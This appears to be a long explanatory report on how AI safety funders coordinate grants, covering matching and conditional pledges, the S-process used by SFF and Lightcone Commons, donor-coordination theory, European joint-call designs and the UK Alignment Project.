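Under a matching pledge, the foundation gives a dollar for every dollar the laboratory raises elsewhere, up to $450,000. The institute can then get $900,000 of research for $450,000. The pledge also gives the laboratory a reason to look for other funders.

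A match works only if the foundation would otherwise have given less. If it would have paid the $450,000 anyway, the match doesn't increase what the institute's money adds. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* who had received a matching pledge through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) writes that "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual". The commenter adds that it would be strange if Moskovitz's money, given through Coefficient, could match his money given through Lightcone Commons. The laboratory would then appear to have a second backer, although Moskovitz had supplied both gifts.

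SFF has special rules for matching pledges. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, calls their implementation "a mess". The organisers explained the details only at the end of the process, and the author suspects that several evaluators left the default settings unchanged. Applicants couldn't predict how asking for a match would affect their chances. Lightcone Commons has dropped the special rules. Applicants can still say they want a match, and evaluators decide for themselves whether it makes the grant more cost-effective.

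### Pledges conditional on others

With a conditional pledge, the foundation promises to give $450,000 only if the institute also gives $450,000. The institute can no longer gain by waiting, because the project won't happen without its share. This works even when each funder values the project at only $600,000, because the institute gains $150,000 if it pays and nothing if it doesn't.

A conditional pledge works only if the institute believes the foundation would withdraw rather than fund the whole project. If a $900,000 project is worth $1.2 million to the foundation, the foundation would still gain $300,000 by paying for everything, so the institute may refuse to contribute and expect it to pay anyway. If the project is worth only $600,000 to the foundation, paying alone would lose it $300,000, so its threat to withdraw is credible. Conditional pledges are therefore most useful for projects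 that no single funder would pay for alone.

Tallinn used a conditional pledge to launch Lightcone Commons, promising the first round $10 million if other funders put in $10 million. The platform's founder, Habryka, published a tentative list of funders in July 2026.

| Funder | First round, $ million |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn (conditional) | 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| Anonymous donor | 3 or more |
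| Another anonymous donor | 2 or more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 2 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about 2 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about 0.2 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about 0.1 |

The listed contributions from funders other than Tallinn total about $14.3 million, which is over the threshold for his $10 million. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, they total about $9.3 million, just under it. So if the condition was strict and the list was right, Moskovitz's contribution decided whether the round had about $24 million or about $9 million. No other funder had that influence, because the round would have met the condition without any one of the others. Tallinn's threat to withhold his money was also fairly credible, since he could have given it through SFF instead.

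Tallinn's condition mainly brought enough other funders into the round for cost-splitting to matter, and did less to increase total spending on AI safety. It required $10 million for this platform, but some of that money would probably have gone to similar projects by another route. Moskovitz, for instance, already gives through Coefficient.

### How the S-process works

Fixed shares, matches and conditional pledges all require funders to agree terms in advance, either for each project or for a whole fund. The S-process is meant to work out the terms for hundreds of projects at once. The "S" stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) announcement of recommendations to two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies.

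In SFF's version, each evaluator first draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose an evaluator rates the first $400,000 for the sabotage project at 10 points per dollar, because it would pay for one researcher and some computing. They rate the next $500,000 at 6 points per dollar and anything beyond that at zero. They rate another project at 8 points per dollar up to $300,000. Software can turn these curves into a funding order, with $400,000 going to the sabotage project first, then $300,000 to the other project, then $500,000 more to the sabotage project. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for the order directly.

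The software then allocates the evaluators' money in turns. At each turn, one evaluator's next dollars go to the project they value most, given what the others have already put in. If someone else has covered the first $400,000 of the sabotage project, our evaluator's money goes to the other project instead. An evaluator's money therefore tends to reach projects further down their list than it would if they were funding alone, so Lightcone Commons advises evaluators to make their lists considerably longer than their expected budgets.

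Funders rank the evaluators in much the same way. A funder might back Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, and then back both. Funders can also rank projects directly and ignore the evaluators. In an interview with Austin Chen, Habryka mentions two more unusual options at SFF: an AI evaluator that has taken part in every round, and a "mean" evaluator that averages everyone's values.

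The last step is for each funder to decide how much to give, so funders can read the evaluators' reasoning first and withdraw if they dislike it. Each funder can compare simulations in which it gives nothing, $1 million or $2 million and see which extra grants each amount would produce. On Lightcone Commons, when one funder makes a change, all the others can respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved its own final allocation. If funders keep responding to each other without settling, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove one of them. Once funders lock in their decisions, they have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't from all future rounds.

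### Splitting the bill

Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Each helps pay only for the part of the cost it is willing to fund. If funder *i* has a budget *B*ᵢ, its share of the dollar that takes a project from *x* to *x* + 1 is *B*ᵢ divided by the combined budgets of all the funders who want the project to get more than *x*.

Suppose funder A has $6 million and wants a project to get up to $900,000. Funder B has $3 million and wants it to get up to $1.2 million. They split the first $900,000 two to one, so A pays $600,000 and B pays $300,000. Only B wants to fund the last $300,000, so B pays all of it. Each pays $600,000 in total, which is 10% of A's budget and 20% of B's.

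Funder B could halve its cost by pretending not to be interested. A would then pay the whole $900,000, and B could add the last $300,000 after the round was over. The project would still get $1.2 million.

| What the funders do | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| B hides its interest and tops up afterwards | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| A hides its interest | $0 | $1,200,000 |
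| Both hide their interest and wait | $0 | $0 |

A is even more tempted, because B is willing to fund the project all the way to $1.2 million and A could get everything it wants without paying. If both try this, they are back in the waiting game.

B can also save money without hiding its interest by bringing a smaller budget to the round. If it brings $1.5 million instead of $3 million, its share of the first $900,000 falls from $300,000 to $180,000. It can then spend the other $1.5 million outside the round, where the money doesn't count toward the split.

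### Can funders get away with gaming it?

The people who run and use the S-process admit that it can be gamed. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* argues that any attempt to game it would be obvious, which would defeat the purpose, and that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try. Lightcone Commons calls its splitting rule imperfect but "good enough". Habryka told Chen that the main trick to watch for is an evaluator ranking an organisation low because they expect someone else to fund it. Catching this is partly the funders' job, which is one of his reasons for having them move last.

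This is fairly convincing for evaluators. An evaluator who praises a project but ranks it near the bottom of a visible list will have to explain why, and funders can send their money elsewhere. It is less convincing for funders. Every funder passes over most of the projects in a round, so B's silence about one looks normal. The simulation may even help B, because it shows how much the others would pay without it. The penalty for failing to pay within two months doesn't apply to B, because B never promised anything.

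B's later grant of $300,000 might reveal what it did, but public lists of grants can be months out of date. The best protection is probably that the same few funders expect to meet again every quarter and want to stay on good terms. The platform could strengthen this by asking funders, when they lock in, to declare any grants they expect to make to the round's applicants by other routes. That would also deal with small official budgets, but it wouldn't stop a funder who is willing to lie.

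### What economists have proved about donor coordination

Economists and computer scientists have studied whether a better rule could remove the temptation. In their models, donors put money into a common pot and report how much they value each project, and a rule divides the pot among the projects. A rule is *efficient* if no other division of the same money would make one donor better off without making another worse off. It is *strategyproof* if no donor can gain by misreporting how much it values a project.

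Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Funding Public Projects*, make the case for the Nash product rule. Suppose donor *i* contributes *C*ᵢ and gets *v*ᵢ(*x*) units of value from each dollar that goes to project *x*, so that its total value *u*ᵢ is the sum over all projects. The rule picks the division of the money that maximises the product of the donors' values, each raised to the power of that donor's contribution:

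*u*₁^*C*₁ × *u*₂^*C*₂ × … × *u*ₙ^*C*ₙ.

The product falls to zero if any donor gets nothing of value, so the rule can't ignore anyone.

In one example, donor A has $6 million and donor B has $3 million. Each values its own favourite project at 1 unit per dollar and the other's at nothing, and both value a third, shared project at 0.8 per dollar. If each funds only its favourite, A gets 6 million units of value and B gets 3 million. The Nash product rule puts all $9 million into the shared project, which gives each donor 7.2 million units.

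The S-process would not fund the project that A and B have in common, because its first principle is that funders pay for what they value most, so each would fund its own favourite. In real rounds, projects eventually have no good use for more money, so funders move down their lists towards shared choices. Even so, the S-process is better at dividing the cost of projects that funders already rank highly than at finding compromises.

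Brandl and colleagues prove that the Nash product rule is efficient, that it spends each donor's money only on projects that donor values, and that donors have a strong incentive to take part. The second result holds because, at the best division, moving a dollar from one funded project to another can't increase the product. This means that for every project *x* that receives money, the sum of *C*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*)/*u*ᵢ over all donors equals 1. If the project receives *d*(*x*) dollars, we can charge donor *i* *C*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*)*d*(*x*)/*u*ᵢ dollars. The charges for each project then cover its cost, and each donor's charges across all projects add up to its contribution. A donor that puts no value on a project pays nothing towards it.

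However, the rule isn't strategyproof, because a funder can gain by understating its interest in a shared project, much as it could under the S-process. Suppose B in the example claims to value the shared project at only 0.25 per dollar. The rule then moves $1 million from the shared project to B's favourite, which raises B's true value from 7.2 million to 7.4 million and lowers A's to 6.4 million.

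No rule for dividing the money can avoid this problem entirely. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker, 2021) studies donors who either approve or disapprove of each project. It proves that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing that each donor has at least one approved project that gets some money. Approving or disapproving is a special case of giving a project a value, so the result also holds when donors can express finer preferences.

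*Balanced Donor Coordination*, by Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), avoids the impossibility by assuming a different kind of donor. Each donor wants money to reach several projects in fixed proportions and cares only about whichever project is furthest behind. For example, a donor might want $2 spent on building tests of AI systems for every $1 spent on running them, because each is useless without the other. Economists call these Leontief preferences. If building tests receives *x* and running them receives *y*, this donor's value is the smaller of *x*/2 and *y*.

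For donors like this, the paper proves that exactly one division of the money is stable, meaning that no group of donors could do better by redirecting its own contributions. That division is efficient and maximises the Nash product. No donor or group of donors can gain by misreporting its preferences. The donors can reach the stable division without a central planner by repeatedly adjusting their gifts in response to one another's, much as funders do at the end of a Lightcone Commons round.

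Few AI safety funders have such preferences. Most would accept somewhat less work on sabotage in exchange for enough extra work on interpretability, so the impossibility result still applies to them. The S-process also can't represent strong links between projects, because each project has its own place in the order. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* warns applicants not to submit two proposals that couldn't both go ahead, since different funders might each fund one. The theory therefore supports the operators' modest claim that their rule is good enough, but it gives no reason to expect that better software will make honesty unnecessary.

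### Lightcone Commons' first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. On top of their grants, funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, which comes to $45,000 on the $900,000 sabotage project. Large funders pay lower rates. The platform's fee covers legal checks, contracts and payments, and funders owe it even if they send the money themselves. A funder that uses its own staff as evaluators can agree with them to waive the 2%.

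Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and the platform aimed to announce its recommendations by about 23 October. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round. In November, Manifund estimated the platform's 2026 giving at $45 million. Since the second round isn't due to finish until January 2027, this suggests that the first grew well beyond the original plan, though some of the $45 million may be money that individual grantmakers can hand out between rounds.

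A good test of the splitting rule would be how many projects had more than one funder, and whether any funder later topped up a project it had ignored during the round. The size of the round is weak evidence of whether the rule worked. Other organisations have begun to build on the platform, which is an early sign of interest. Ought, a nonprofit, for example, sponsors the Epistemics Fund, a themed fund whose applicants also automatically enter the main Lightcone Commons round.

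### What went wrong in SFF's 2026 round

SFF has used the S-process for much longer, and its 2026 round shows how the method can fail even when nobody cheats. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the round's evaluators, argues that the fund's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money, and that SFF is clearly better than nothing. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the whole critique in the comments.

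Some evaluators drew curves that didn't match their opinions. One initially entered curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed them after the author objected. The commenter, who may have been that evaluator, thinks the choice made more sense in context. The software treats a curve as a precise statement of what someone values, so a careless setting can cost an organisation a large grant. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes the related difficulty of reflecting many conflicting considerations in one number for the value of the next dollar.

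The critique says that evaluators paid too little attention to funging. The software didn't show clearly how long an applicant's money would last or whether Good Ventures was likely to fund the applicant, and nobody trained evaluators to ask. The S-process prevents double payment among funders in a round, but evaluators still have to guess what funders outside it will do. When a funder as large as Coefficient stays outside, that guess can matter more than the rule for splitting costs within the round.

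Outside funders, in turn, can't easily predict what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) will give. SFF estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20–40 million in total, but Tallinn and Moskovitz put $63 million into the main round alone. The S-process protects SFF's funders by letting them decide last. Budgets therefore stay open until the end, and even the evaluators had little idea what any applicant would receive. A foundation that wanted to fill the gaps SFF left would have had to wait for the results.

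SFC, which runs the rounds, disputed parts of the critique. It said evaluators had tools for dividing up the roughly 200 applications, and had to skim all of them but form opinions on only 50. It also investigated complaints about lost work and found that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. SFC didn't answer the point about funging.

Habryka told Chen that SFC had blocked advance grants to advocacy organisations after about 25 of them had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million, and said it finally pushed him to build a separate platform. His account is that of a competitor, but the incident shows that a neutral formula for splitting costs doesn't make the whole process neutral, because whoever runs a round still decides which projects can enter it.

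## How a joint call is built

In a joint call, the funders agree on the scope, how they will choose the winners and other terms before anyone applies. Each applicant then gets one decision from all of them. The S-process requires much less agreement in advance, because each funder makes its own decisions and software works out the shares.

Two funders that open separate calls on the same subject with the same deadline are not running a joint call, because a laboratory still has to apply twice and the two panels may disagree. A pooled fund doesn't necessarily involve a joint call either, because the body that holds the money might seek out projects instead of inviting proposals.

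Governments have by far the most experience with joint calls. By the end of 2023, networks of public funders in Europe had run more than 850 of them, worth about €10.4 billion, according to the *Annual Report 2023* of ERA-LEARN, an EU-funded service that advises these networks. Many of the calls came from ERA-NET, a scheme the EU started in 2002 to get national funders to work together. In later versions of the scheme, the EU adds its own money to the calls. The Belmont Forum, which brings together funders of research on global environmental change, and Weave, an agreement among European research councils, use different designs.

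### Who does what

Funders can divide up the work in six main ways.

| Design | Sets the scope | Receives applications | Reviews | Decides | Signs contracts and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel calls | Each funder, within a shared theme | Each funder | Each funder | Each funder | Each funder |
| Virtual common pot | All funders together | Shared call office | Joint panel | All funders, following the panel's ranking | Each funder, for its own applicants |
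| Real common pot | All funders together | Shared call office | Joint panel | Joint body | Central office |
| Mixed pot | All funders together | Shared call office | Joint panel | All funders, following the panel's ranking | Each funder, with shared money filling gaps |
| Lead agency | Lead agency's own scheme | Lead agency, with copies to the others | Lead agency | Lead agency recommends and the others accept | Each funder, for its own applicants |
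| Host body | Host, often after consulting contributors | Host | Host | Host, sometimes with contributors | Host or each contributor |

In parallel calls, each funder selects projects separately, so these are not strictly joint calls. They are easy to arrange because the funders need to agree only on a theme and perhaps a timetable. But a project that needs money from two funders has to be selected by both.

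### Virtual and real common pots

In a virtual common pot, funders promise money to the same call, but each pays only its own applicants, usually those in its own country. ERA-LEARN's *Guide on co-funded European Partnerships* (2026) describes how this works in the EU's current schemes. The funders agree on the text of the call and commit their budgets before they know how many good applications will arrive. Researchers from several countries then form a team, and one member submits a short proposal for the team.

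Each funder checks whether its own researchers qualify under its national rules. If any partner is ineligible, the team cannot submit a full proposal. Independent experts rank the full proposals, another expert reports on how the selection went, and the funders support projects in ranked order. Each funder then signs a contract with the researchers in its own country and monitors their work.

In a real common pot, the funders send their money to a central office, which pays all the winners. A joint body chooses the best proposals wherever the applicants live. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds* explains that the funders have to accept the joint body's decisions.

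Suppose funders in countries A, B and C commit £4 million, £2 million and £2 million to a joint call. Reviewers rank ten projects that cost £1 million each. From best to worst, the projects come from A, A, B, A, B, B, A, A, C and C.

With a virtual pot, A pays for its four best projects, at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. B pays for ranks 3 and 5, and C for ranks 9 and 10. B's project at rank 6 and A's at rank 8 get nothing, because both funders have run out of money. A real pot pays for ranks 1 to 8, so C's researchers receive nothing even though C puts in £2 million.

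The funders could also mix the two designs. If each puts half its budget into a shared pot and keeps the rest for its own applicants, the reserved money funds the applicants ranked 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the shared money funds those ranked 4 to 7.

| Design | Ranks funded | A's researchers get (A pays £4M) | B's researchers get (B pays £2M) | C's researchers get (C pays £2M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual pot | 1–5, 7, 9, 10 | £4M | £2M | £2M |
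| Half shared | 1–7, 9 | £4M | £3M | £1M |
| Real pot | 1–8 | £5M | £3M | £0 |

All three designs fund eight projects. The virtual pot replaces ranks 6 and 8 with ranks 9 and 10, which is a serious loss only if ranks 9 and 10 are much worse. The real pot's advantage also depends on C taking part. If C expects to get nothing and stays out, the remaining £6 million pays for ranks 1 to 6, and C can fund its own two projects at home. The only difference from the virtual pot is then that rank 6 gets money instead of rank 7.

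### Why governments choose the virtual pot

Governments have strongly preferred virtual pots. *An assessment of the impact of the FP7 ERA-NET scheme* (Doussineau, Harrap and colleagues, 2014) examines how European networks paid for joint calls from 2004 to 2013. The virtual pot was always the most popular design, and no network used a real pot in 2013, although the European Commission had promoted real and mixed pots. The assessment concludes that national organisations have "no appetite" for funding research in other countries.

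Part of the reason is legal. Doussineau and colleagues found that ministries, which often take part in these networks directly, have less flexibility than research agencies. A virtual pot also protects a government from embarrassment, because C's money either goes to C's researchers or stays with C. With a real pot, a minister might have to explain to parliament why £2 million went to laboratories abroad. This is most likely to happen in countries whose researchers already struggle to compete.

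C loses less in the real pot than the table suggests, because it can use the published results of research done in A and B. But governments also want to build up expertise at home. *Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020* (Gøtke, Amanatidou and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey in which national funders' motives for joining included raising the international profile of their own researchers.

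Funders can set up a real pot if they want one. In 2009, thirteen humanities research councils pooled their money with the EU's to pay for 19 projects worth nearly €16.4 million, according to *Humanities in the European Research Area announces winners* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The same network, HERA, later used a virtual pot for a programme on the uses of the past, and the EU paid 33% of the budget, according to CORDIS.

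The Belmont Forum adopted the virtual pot in its founding principles, under which its calls will not require a common pot or funding across borders. A team with members in the United States, South Africa and Japan therefore receives money from three separate funders.

### When one funder runs out of money

Virtual pots work less well when each project has researchers in several countries, as most European joint calls require. If one funder runs out of money, a project can fail even though its other funders are ready to pay.

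Suppose A, B and C have the same budgets as before, but each £1 million project now splits its costs equally between two countries. The eight best projects, in order, are AB, AB, BC, AB, AB, AC, BC and AC. B spends its last £500,000 on the fourth project, so it can't pay its half of the fifth.

Under ERA-NET Cofund, the version of the scheme that ran from 2014, funders had to support projects in ranked order, without skipping any. ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015) explains that if they did skip one, the projects ranked below it did not count towards the EU's contribution.

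| Rule | Ranks funded | National money spent, out of £8M |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first gap | 1–4 | £4M |
| Skip projects that a funder can't afford | 1–4, 6, 8 | £6M |
| Fill gaps with £1M of extra shared money | 1–8 | £7M |

The extra £1 million pays B's half of the proposals ranked 5 and 7. It also lets A and C spend £3 million that they had already set aside but would not have spent if funding had stopped at the first gap.

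European networks use EU money in much the same way. Dividing it in proportion to each country's spending gives every funder a predictable amount but may leave gaps in the list. Using all of it to fill gaps usually pays for the most projects but may leave some funders with no EU money. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* describes both approaches and a compromise between them. Two-thirds of the nine networks in the 2015 survey chose the compromise and held back 30–50% of the EU money to balance budgets. The rest planned to put all of it in a common pot.

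ERA-LEARN's 2026 guide gives an example with five funders, each of which has winning projects that cost €500,000. One has only €200,000 to spend. If the EU paid a flat 30% of everyone's costs, that funder would get €150,000 and still be €150,000 short. The network instead gives it €300,000 and gives only €75,000 to a funder with €800,000 available. All the projects can then go ahead, and the EU's total contribution doesn't change. ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* therefore advises funders not to insist on equal shares, though they should first look for more money in their own countries.

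Funders can also prevent gaps earlier in the process. Some networks invite full proposals worth only 2 to 3.5 times each funder's budget, or ask funders to increase their budgets after seeing the short proposals. Others use a coarse scoring scale so that several projects tie, and then choose the ones they can afford. This formally respects the ranking, but which of the tied projects get funded depends on the budgets.

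### Lead agencies

Under a lead agency agreement, one funder reviews a project and the others rely on its review. Weave uses this method for projects in up to three countries. Science Europe's *Weave launches to transform the way cross-border research is funded* explains that the researchers choose a main applicant, who applies to the research council in their own country. That council evaluates the whole project and sends its recommendation to the others. Each council then pays for the part of the work done in its country.

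The agreement still leaves some paperwork. *Weave*, a guide from the Swedish research council Formas, says that the other applicants must also submit the proposal to their own councils for administrative reasons. Each council still checks that its own researchers are eligible.

The main benefit of a single review is that researchers avoid what F.R.S.-FNRS's *Information session on Weave for Belgian researchers* (2026) calls "double jeopardy", in which a project has to win two competitions. If two councils each funded 20% of applications and their judgements were unrelated, only 4% of joint projects would win both. Real reviewers agree more often than chance, so the true figure would be between 4% and 20%, compared with 20% under a single review.

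A funder has to trust another council's standards to accept its review. According to Switzerland's research council, the SNSF, Weave projects compete directly with national ones, and the councils aim to support those in the top 20% of each round. This lets them share a standard without a joint panel. They also don't set a joint theme or a separate budget, so Weave is a standing agreement attached to existing calls. Funders could use the same procedure for a themed call on AI safety.

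A partner council gives up some control over its spending, because it doesn't know in advance how many projects the others will recommend. If the lead agency misjudges a project, its partners also act on that mistake, because no second panel reviews the project. That risk may still be worth taking in AI safety, where reviewers are scarce.

### Host bodies

One organisation runs the call and lets others contribute. This suits a company that wants to offer computing time, or a small foundation that has money but no staff to run a competition. The UK's AI Security Institute brought outside funders into its Alignment Project in roughly this way.

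The Belmont Forum combines a host with a virtual pot, in which each funder pays its own researchers. Its secretariat supports the calls, while the funders that join each call prepare it and select projects. Organisations that aren't members can also join, contributing money or help in kind. The Forum tries to involve supporters early enough for them to help set the scope, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The Belmont Forum reports that at least 60 members and partners had supported its 23 calls by 2024.

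A host saves the other funders from setting up an office, but they depend on its staff and rules. Before the call opens, contributors need to agree on whether they can refuse to pay for a project the host selects. Otherwise, a contributor could withdraw after the ranking appears and leave a funding gap.

### What the evaluations measured

Under an earlier version of the ERA-NET scheme, about 18% of the EU's contribution went unspent on average. Gøtke and colleagues, an expert group advising the European Commission, found that this happened mainly because researchers in some countries won too few projects to use up their national budgets. This also reduced the EU money that came with those budgets.

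Two later networks planned for this problem and did much better. WaterWorks 2014, which funded water research, used 94% of the money its members had committed. E-Rare-3, which funded research on rare diseases, supported 19 of 21 recommended projects and received its full EU contribution. It had studied which funders ran short in earlier calls, so it could ask them to raise their budgets or limit the size of grants. The expert group chose both networks as examples of good practice, so a typical call probably did worse.

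*Evaluation of the Belmont Forum* (Vermeer, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues, 2020) puts the cost of the Forum's secretariat at 4–5% of the money in its calls. In the evaluators' experience, running a simple national programme costs 7–10%, and 12–15% is not unusual for a complex one. The Belmont figure leaves out what members spent on selecting projects and handling grants, which the evaluators asked for but couldn't get, so it is impossible to tell whether the Forum's calls were cheaper overall.

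The figure was also low partly because the secretariat was short of staff. It had the equivalent of 3.8 full-time employees, most of them lent by members, and the evaluators recommended five or six.

The members' own costs can be substantial. In the ERA-NET survey, preparing a call and its related activities usually took each coordinator or partner at least three months of one person's time. An average call involved 16 countries and €21.6 million. If one funder in each country spent three months on it, they would spend four person-years in total. At €100,000 per person-year, that would cost €400,000, or nearly 2% of the call's budget, not including the cost of reviewing applications.

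More participants thought that the benefits outweighed the costs than thought the opposite, by 44% to 28% among coordinators and 41% to 18% among other partners. Participants saw lasting collaboration between funders as the main benefit, which suggests that some of the work also helps with later calls.

Research from joint calls also compares well with other research. Vermeer and colleagues found that papers funded through the Belmont Forum had about as much scientific impact as those funded by the European Research Council, which is known for selecting excellent projects. ESRC's *NORFACE Evaluation Final Report* (2024) found that a network of European social science funders produced more research outputs and impact than similar international schemes. But these comparisons can't rule out that the same researchers would have done equally good work with separate grants.

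### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety funders can avoid some of these costs. A call with three funders needs much less negotiation than one with 16, and some of the European workload comes from EU accounting rules. Gøtke and colleagues describe hours of discussion about a single rule on how networks could use EU money. But preparation still has a fixed cost. If three funders each spend three months on a call, preparation costs €75,000 at the same salary, which is less than 1% of a €10 million call but 5% of a €1.5 million one.

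The gap problem should also be smaller, because AI safety funders can support projects at a single laboratory instead of requiring partners in several countries. Such a requirement could encourage applicants to add partners for show. One network in the 2015 survey received proposals that named partners in several countries but left almost all the work to one.

Private donors can spend across borders more easily than most ministries, so they have less reason to choose a virtual pot. But they may have other restrictions, such as funding only charities or only certain subjects, and these can create gaps in the same way. The European record is also a poor guide to pooling money with one dominant donor. The EU provided about 30% of the money for ERA-NET Cofund but let the national funders choose projects, whereas Coefficient Giving might supply most of a pot and want a large say in how to spend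 it.

A foundation could instead take the role the EU has in a mixed pot. Governments would pay for their own researchers, and the foundation would fill the gaps in the ranking. In the example with shared projects, £1 million from a foundation would let four more projects go ahead, with governments paying three-quarters of the cost. The EU already allows foundations to join national funders in some joint calls, as CORDIS's *Support for policy makers* explains.

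This arrangement could bring back the waiting game. If B knows the foundation will fill any gap, it can commit £1 million instead of £2 million and let the foundation pay the rest. ERA-HDHL, a European network on diet and health, limited this with two rules. A funder could not receive more from the gap-filling money than it had spent on projects itself, and no funder could take more than 25% of the total. With only three public funders, a foundation would probably need a limit above 25%, but it could keep the first rule and announce both rules before anyone commits a budget.

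## The joint calls that AI safety funders have run

The three main joint schemes for AI safety research, all set up since October 2023, have together offered roughly $56 million. A British government institute leads the largest, the Alignment Project. Foundations, a company and a public agency have a joint call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, and an association of AI companies runs the AI Safety Fund.

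### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million and nine partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists public funders from Britain and Canada, the Canadian research charity CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Six more partners joined in February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports £12 million in new money and a total of £27 million.

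The announcements give figures for only three contributions. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Canada offered up to C$1 million, or a little over £500,000. That leaves about £16 million of the £27 million with no stated source, or more if the total doesn't include the credits, which is unclear. The British government probably supplied much of it, since its institute leads the project.

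### Cash, credits and investment

The Alignment Project offers cash, computing time and investment, and what a team can get depends partly on its type of organisation. Universities and nonprofits receive grants and can also request computing time. Companies may instead receive venture capital from private funders, who take a share of the company in return (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

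Credits are worth most to a laboratory that would otherwise have bought the computing. If the sabotage project needs $400,000 of computing, credits could cover it and leave the cash for researchers, but a mathematician working on proofs may need hardly any computing. Credits also cost AWS less than their face value if researchers spend them on machines that would otherwise stand idle. Adding £5 million of credits to a cash total can therefore overstate both what the donor gives up and what researchers gain.

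Venture capital investors normally want a company to make money, so a start-up with a good safety idea but no likely customers could satisfy UK AISI's reviewers and still get no investment. The institute's announcement of the results gives no figure for investments, so it is hard to tell how much venture capital contributed to the scheme.

The partners' money seems to have made longer projects possible. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it paid for directly, but 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A two-year project like the one on sabotage would probably have needed partner funding. The Alignment Project also offers larger grants, up to £1 million and sometimes more, while UK AISI's own Challenge Fund offers at most £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

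### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

UK AISI handled the applications and most of the review, so the scheme is mainly a call run by its host body. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. The institute's researchers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet every criterion.

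Each shortlisted team then worked for about four weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped improve the plan and the budget. Sponsors didn't sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, because they might have favoured the teams they had helped. A selection board made the final decisions, though the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms.

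The call funded 60 of more than 800 applications, a success rate of about 7.5%. UK AISI's own staff made roughly 700 of the 740 or so rejections at the shortlisting stage, and the independent panel then chose the 60 projects from a shortlist of 101. A partner that wanted to affect the selection would have needed to take part in the shortlisting or help set the criteria.

The winners came from eight countries, although applications came from 42. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. UK AISI describes three of them in some detail:

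- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is whether a system that deliberately forgets some things would behave better.
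- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This might let developers predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on, and steer it towards safer ones.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board guides the research direction, and nothing suggests that it chose LawZero for a grant. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, but it didn't explain in the announcement how it handled this one. The field has so few senior people that a call that excluded its advisers' organisations would lose some strong applicants. Publishing who stepped aside from which decision would therefore be a better safeguard.

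### Canada's reserved share

Canada's contribution works like a small virtual pot attached to the British scheme. The Canadian AI Safety Institute provides up to C$1 million through CIFAR "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

Four Canadian projects each won C$165,000 for one year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). One uses game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave. Another studies whether corrective training after a model's release can be trusted as a safety measure. A third uses simulated physics data to study how models learn, and the fourth uses statistics to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch.

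The four grants total C$660,000, leaving C$340,000 of the original C$1 million. CIFAR may extend the grants for a second year, but that would cover only two extensions at the same rate. The remaining money can't go to a higher-ranked project in another country. The arrangement gave Canada the use of a large international competition and UK AISI's expert support without having to set up either, and its minister could announce grants to Canadian researchers. UK AISI hasn't published the ranking, so it is impossible to say whether reserving the money for Canadian researchers changed who won.

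### The second round that did not open

When the grants were announced in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The round didn't open, so no terms or list of partners were ever published. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

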